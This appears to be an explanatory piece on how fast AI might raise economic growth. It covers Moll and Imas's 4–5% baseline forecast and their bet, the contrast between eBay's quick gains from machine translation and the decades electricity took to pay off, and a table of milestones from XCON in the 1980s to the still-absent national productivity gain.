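Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in capabilities is already under way but will affect GDP with "long and variable lags". They consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. Even that would be an enormous change, because an economy growing at 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years. They have also bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. Winning that bet would be weak evidence for their baseline, since growth of 1% a year would win it too.

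Economists most need to know how much firms must reorganise their work before they benefit from AI. eBay changed very little to use machine translation and its sales rose almost at once, whereas factory owners had to redesign their buildings to take advantage of electricity, and their gains took decades. If most uses of AI were like eBay's, the gains should already appear in national statistics. They don't, which suggests that the gains will take longer to arrive or be smaller.

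The table orders the main thresholds roughly from the easiest to meet to the hardest.

| Threshold | Date | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves one company a lot of money | 1980s | XCON saved $25 million a year (Time) |
| Neural networks do routine commercial work | 1990s | Several million cheques read a day (LeCun and colleagues) |
| AI measurably changes one market | 2014 | Exports on eBay up 10.9% (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) |
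| Neural networks reach a mass public inside other products | 2015–2017 | Android speech recognition, 30 billion Facebook translations a week (Schmidhuber) |
| A mass public knowingly uses AI | From late 2022 | ChatGPT's growth to more than 1.2 billion weekly users |
| Spending on AI affects national output and prices | 2025–2026 | Data-centre investment, dearer memory chips (Carollo and colleagues) |
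| Using AI clearly raises national productivity | Not yet | No gain in TFP by Mihov's calculation, and about half a percentage point since 2019 by Furman's (冯) |
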